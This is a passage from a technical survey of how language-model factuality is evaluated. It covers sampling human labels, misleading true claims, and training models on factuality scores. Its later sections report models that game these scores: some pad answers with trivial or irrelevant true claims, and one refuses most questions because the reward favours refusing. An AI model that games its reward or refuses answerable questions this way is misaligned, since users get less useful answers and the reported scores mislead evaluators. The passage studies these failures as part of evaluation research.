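Groups can also reflect the subject or the checker's confidence. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) extends PPI to such groups because an automatic rater's accuracy can vary between them. For example, a correct answer may be easy to confirm in Wikipedia, while a search for a wrong one may find no evidence for or against it. For a factuality benchmark, it would make sense to separate famous people from obscure ones and accepted claims from rejected ones.

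The large test closest to claim-level factuality is in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). It includes 19 question-answering systems, with 1,000 answers from each that people had judged as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence. Liu and colleagues hid these labels, revealed 250 at a time and measured how closely each method recovered the full human score.

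Dividing the answers into ten groups by automatic score more than halved the mean squared error for over half of the systems. After this grouping, even the best possible linear correction, calculated with all the human labels, reduced the remaining error by only 1.5% to 5.3%.

Using the automatic scores to decide how many labels each group received was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half, but increased it by 72% for another. That system's top group had automatic scores close to 1, so the method cut the group's labels from 25 to 5, but people found support for only 77% of the group's answers. A fact-checker that is confidently wrong would cause the same problem.

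Liu and colleagues recommend starting by allocating labels to groups in proportion to their size and taking a weighted average of the human labels. They also tried using a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. For 17 of the 19 systems, a cautious version of this method gave better estimates than allocating labels from the automatic scores alone. But its ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time.

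### A budget of 1,000 labels

Suppose a team wants to measure one model's precision with 1,000 answers of 30 claims each, and wants the result to apply to similar questions outside the test. The checker costs little, so it judges all 30,000 claims and accepts 88.5%. The team has $7,500 for human labels, which buys 1,000 at JSFactCheckBench's price of $7.50 per claim. The true precision is 90%, and the within-answer correlation is 0.1.

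| Plan | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Checker's score without human labels | ±0.7 points, but around 88.5% |
| All claims in 33 answers, human labels only | ±3.7 points |
| One claim from each of 1,000 answers, human labels only | ±1.9 points |
| 1,000 claims from all answers, in proportion to the checker's verdicts | ±1.6 points |
| 740 accepted claims and 260 rejected ones | ±1.5 points |

The checker alone has the narrowest interval, 87.8% to 89.2%, but it misses the true value. Among the plans with human labels, most of the improvement comes from spreading the labels over many answers. Using the checker improves the result further, while the exact split between accepted and rejected claims makes little difference.

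With the last plan, the team might find that 715 of the 740 accepted claims and 102 of the 260 rejected ones are true. The estimate is then

$$0.885 \times \frac{715}{740} + 0.115 \times \frac{102}{260} \approx 90.0\%$$

The margin of 1.5 points has two sources. Labelling only 1,000 of the 30,000 claims would give a margin of 1.3 points by itself, and testing only 1,000 questions would give 0.7. The total is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two margins. Labelling more claims would reduce only the first.

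Comparing two models is harder. If the team splits the budget and labels 500 claims from each, the margin for the difference between them is about 2.8 points. The team could then detect a gap of 5 points but not one of 2. Labelling all 60,000 claims would cost $450,000 and still leave a margin of about 0.9 points, because the test has only 1,000 questions. The margin would be smaller if the models tended to fail on the same questions.

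## True claims that mislead and training that exploits the score

Even if a checker judged every claim correctly, a misleading answer could still get a perfect score. Here is one about Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist:

> Ilse Varnholt ran a herbarium in Copenhagen until 1940. In 1939, forty boxes of rare mosses disappeared from it. The police questioned Varnholt twice. Nobody ever found the boxes.

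Suppose the encyclopedia supports all of this, but adds that a porter confessed to burning the boxes for heat, and that the police questioned Varnholt because Varnholt had reported the loss. The answer's precision is 100%, but most readers would still suspect Varnholt of theft. A checker that judges claims one at a time can't find the problem, because no single claim is false.

### Padding with trivial claims

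The simplest way to get a high score without informing anyone is to add statements that are almost always true. If 10 of a biography's 20 claims are true, adding 20 claims such as "Varnholt was a person" raises precision from 50% to 75% and also raises F1@K.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far training can exploit the score by training two models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. One was GPT-2, a 2019 model that contains very little information about most people.

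| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than a much better model's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one true fact to repeat.

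Core is an extra step between splitting and checking that selects which claims count. No selected claim may follow from another, so "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11" can't both count. Most or all of the selected claims must also follow from the answer's own text. Among the sets that meet these conditions, Core picks the one with the largest total weight, where the weight of a claim *c* is

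$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

*H* is a list of statements true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous", and a model estimates the claim's probability given that list. A nearly certain claim has a weight close to 0, while a claim with a probability of one in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9. Core also drops any claim that follows directly from the list.

The weights also stop a model from earning credit by naming every possibility. "The coin landed heads and tails" splits into two claims, one of which must be true, so its precision is 50%. Core instead selects the unsplit statement, because its probability is far lower than those of its two halves combined. That statement is false, so the score is 0.

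Core lowered the scores of the deliberately bad texts in every test, including those on two categories of WildHallucinations entities. But it also lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels to show whether the claims Core removed from those answers were trivial.

### Two people in one biography

Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of a different Dick Hanley, known for American football. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore.

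Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people with Wikipedia pages (4.6 on average). They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. They scored the biographies with a metric they developed, D-FActScore, which first groups the claims that a reader without background knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group's claims against that page alone. D-FActScore does not penalize an answer for covering two people if it clearly describes them separately.

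Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied the passages more closely, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at separating facts about different people.

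An automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 groups the claims, ranked the models in the same order but showed only about half of Llama's drop (from 95.3% to 86.4%). The method also needs a source with one page per person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which person each page is about. WildHallucinations avoids this problem by leaving out ambiguous names, so it hardly tests for this kind of error.

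### True events in a false order

Changing the order of events can change who seems to be to blame. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie test set starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, presenting each as the next thing that happened. Two annotators checked 200 of these altered summaries. At every level of shuffling, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the individual events intact.

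The results below give the chance that a method scores a correct summary higher than an altered one, with 50% for guessing.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5% |
| AlignScore (judges sentence by sentence) | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 65.3% |

Judging the whole text helped, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model even in 2025, still failed more than a third of the time. Among the Qwen3 models, the result rose from 50.9% with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5% with 32 billion, so current models may well do much better.

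DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues built, keeps the separate claims but adds a check of their order:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here *α* is the share of claims that describe events, *S<sub>E</sub>* is the precision of those claims, *S<sub>D</sub>* is the precision of the other claims, and *S<sub>O</sub>* is the share of event pairs in the right order. If eight of ten claims describe events, all ten are supported and a quarter of the event pairs are in the wrong order, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 80%. FActScore would give 100%. But on MontageLie, DoveScore was only one point better than having the same model read the whole summary.

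Strictly speaking, the altered summaries do contain false statements. Presenting the violence as happening after the outing makes a claim about their order, which FActScore misses because the splitter does not extract it. Splitting can also lose a causal link, as with the sentence about Chuck Norris's reputation. A splitter that recovers links of time and cause, as VeriFact is designed to do, could catch some of these errors. It would not help with the paragraph about Varnholt, because the false conclusion does not appear in the text.

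### Leaving out the decisive fact

Measuring recall can help here if the list of expected facts includes the porter's confession. But with 20 equally weighted facts, leaving it out lowers recall by only five points, the same as leaving out Varnholt's birthplace. Doubling the confession's weight would raise the loss to 9.5 points. A list built from other models' answers would lack the confession if those models had left it out too.

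Research on misleading news addresses omissions more directly. *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, a 2025 paper on detecting misinformation, sorts omissions into eight types, such as leaving out comparisons, consequences or the severity of a risk. Omissions that simplify a complex issue were more common in real news than in misinformation, so an omission alone is weak evidence of deception. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise news previews that mislead by omission, using the full article as the standard. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that writes out the missing fact before judging an article.

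*RCMN* (2026) reports that models given only a message and some context could often predict how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when that depended on missing information. A benchmark with stored pages, such as WildHallucinations, already has much of the missing context, but its checker uses the pages only to look up claims that the answer contains.

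### Training a model to raise its score

These weaknesses matter more once developers train models on the scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is factual precision, the model can raise its score by becoming more accurate, but also by writing less, staying vague or changing the subject.

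At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and continued with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. To prevent such answers, they combined three rewards:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, J$$

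*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. The first term is nearly the precision. Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero and discourages very short answers, since the term is 0.5 for an answer with one claim and 0.98 for an answer with fifty, if all the claims are supported. The second term rewards detail. *J* is 1 if another model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise.

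They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
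| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail reward | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger detail reward | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision wrote the least helpful answers. Training had led it to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by eleven. Training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers gave almost the same precision (67.8%), but a win rate of only 37.8%.

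*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance, a reward for general quality, and a penalty for length. A checklist should reduce the reward for off-topic facts, but someone has to prepare one for every training question.

Chen and colleagues also used different models to judge answers during training and in the final test. Llama-3.3-70B checked the claims during training, while VeriScore's own fine-tuned models checked them in the final test, where GPT-4o also replaced a small Llama model as the judge of helpfulness. This makes the gains less likely to come from the quirks of one checking model. But both checks use VeriScore's procedure and Google's search results, so a weakness in the procedure would inflate the final score as well. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that no people checked the answers.

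### Training a model to drop doubtful claims

Luo and colleagues used a method called calibration-aware generation to train models to omit or soften doubtful material. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and the step gets a label such as "reliable" or "unreliable" depending on the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. The model being trained learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer.

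On a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average F1@K by 3.5 points, while reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward lowered it by 0.5 points. A further round of training with a larger teacher model added 1.5 points.

The final answers from Qwen3-8B became 63% shorter while F1@K rose, so much of the deleted text probably consisted of unsupported claims or material that added nothing to the score. But VeriScore produced both the training labels and the final scores. If it tends to reject true claims about obscure subjects, the model learns to omit them, and its score rises because VeriScore would have rejected them again. A final test with human labels, or at least with other evidence, would show how much of the improvement is real.

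### Five methods repeated by other researchers

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these training methods.

| Method | Training | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Pairs of better and worse answers | Higher factual precision |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences labelled good or bad | F1@100 above the model's own average, and supported sentences |
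| KnowRL | Reinforcement learning | Correct short answers, refusals, sound reasoning and the right format |
| FactGRPO | Reinforcement learning | The three-part reward from Meta |
| FAITH | Reinforcement learning | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model seems not to know |

The researchers first repeated each method in its original setting, as far as the published code and data allowed. None of the results held up in full. FLAME improved biographies by 2.6 points more than ordinary preference training, compared with the published 5.6. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but a smaller model that the researchers retrained without part of the original data got 2.6 points worse. FAITH gained 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 in the matching published test.

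KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA did reproduce, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions. Accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because it excludes refusals, and the model now refused 93% of the questions instead of 10%. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, an attempt scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds.

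For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with all five methods and scored the results with VeriScore. These are the scores for 490 biographies. The last two columns give credit only for claims that another model judged relevant to the question.

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
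| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

FAITH had the best precision because it answered in about three words. Apart from that, the only statistically significant improvement was FactGRPO's 1.7 points on F1@20 with relevant claims. Adding one more model to the pool raised the median number of claims from 20 to 23, and with *K* set to 23 the gain was no longer significant. On 248 factual requests from users, no method improved significantly on the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

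The methods may still work. In this comparison, the researchers trained each one only once, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and often used less training than the original studies. FactGRPO was trained for about a tenth as many steps as in its original study, so the large gains that Meta reported remain untested.

They also found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 for factuality and nothing for relevance, which could have added at most 0.1. (This version had trained without the relevance reward, but restoring it made no measurable difference.)

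Amatya and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting its reward, but the evidence for that is weaker than the example suggests. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant supported claims, and the share was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long answers. The reward clearly gives credit for such claims, but this short training run does not seem to have made them more common.

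### How much the scoring changed the results

Changing the scoring usually had a larger effect than changing the training method:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Credit only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on users' requests |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points, and FLAME and FactGRPO overtake the untrained model |
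| Raise *K* from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 44.2% to 33.1% |
| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on users' requests rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |

These figures exclude FAITH in the first two rows because it made hardly any claims. Two extraction runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The relevance filter had a similar bias: it was correct on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the drops in the first row of the table are probably too large.

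If the same error rates applied to all the biographies, the untrained model's precision would be

$$0.351 \times 0.97 + 0.649 \times 0.35 \approx 57\%$$

instead of 35%. This is a very rough estimate, because the sample contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, and the rates leave out the claims on which the two people disagreed. But a correction of 22 points would be three times the largest difference in precision between any two of the models that wrote long biographies.
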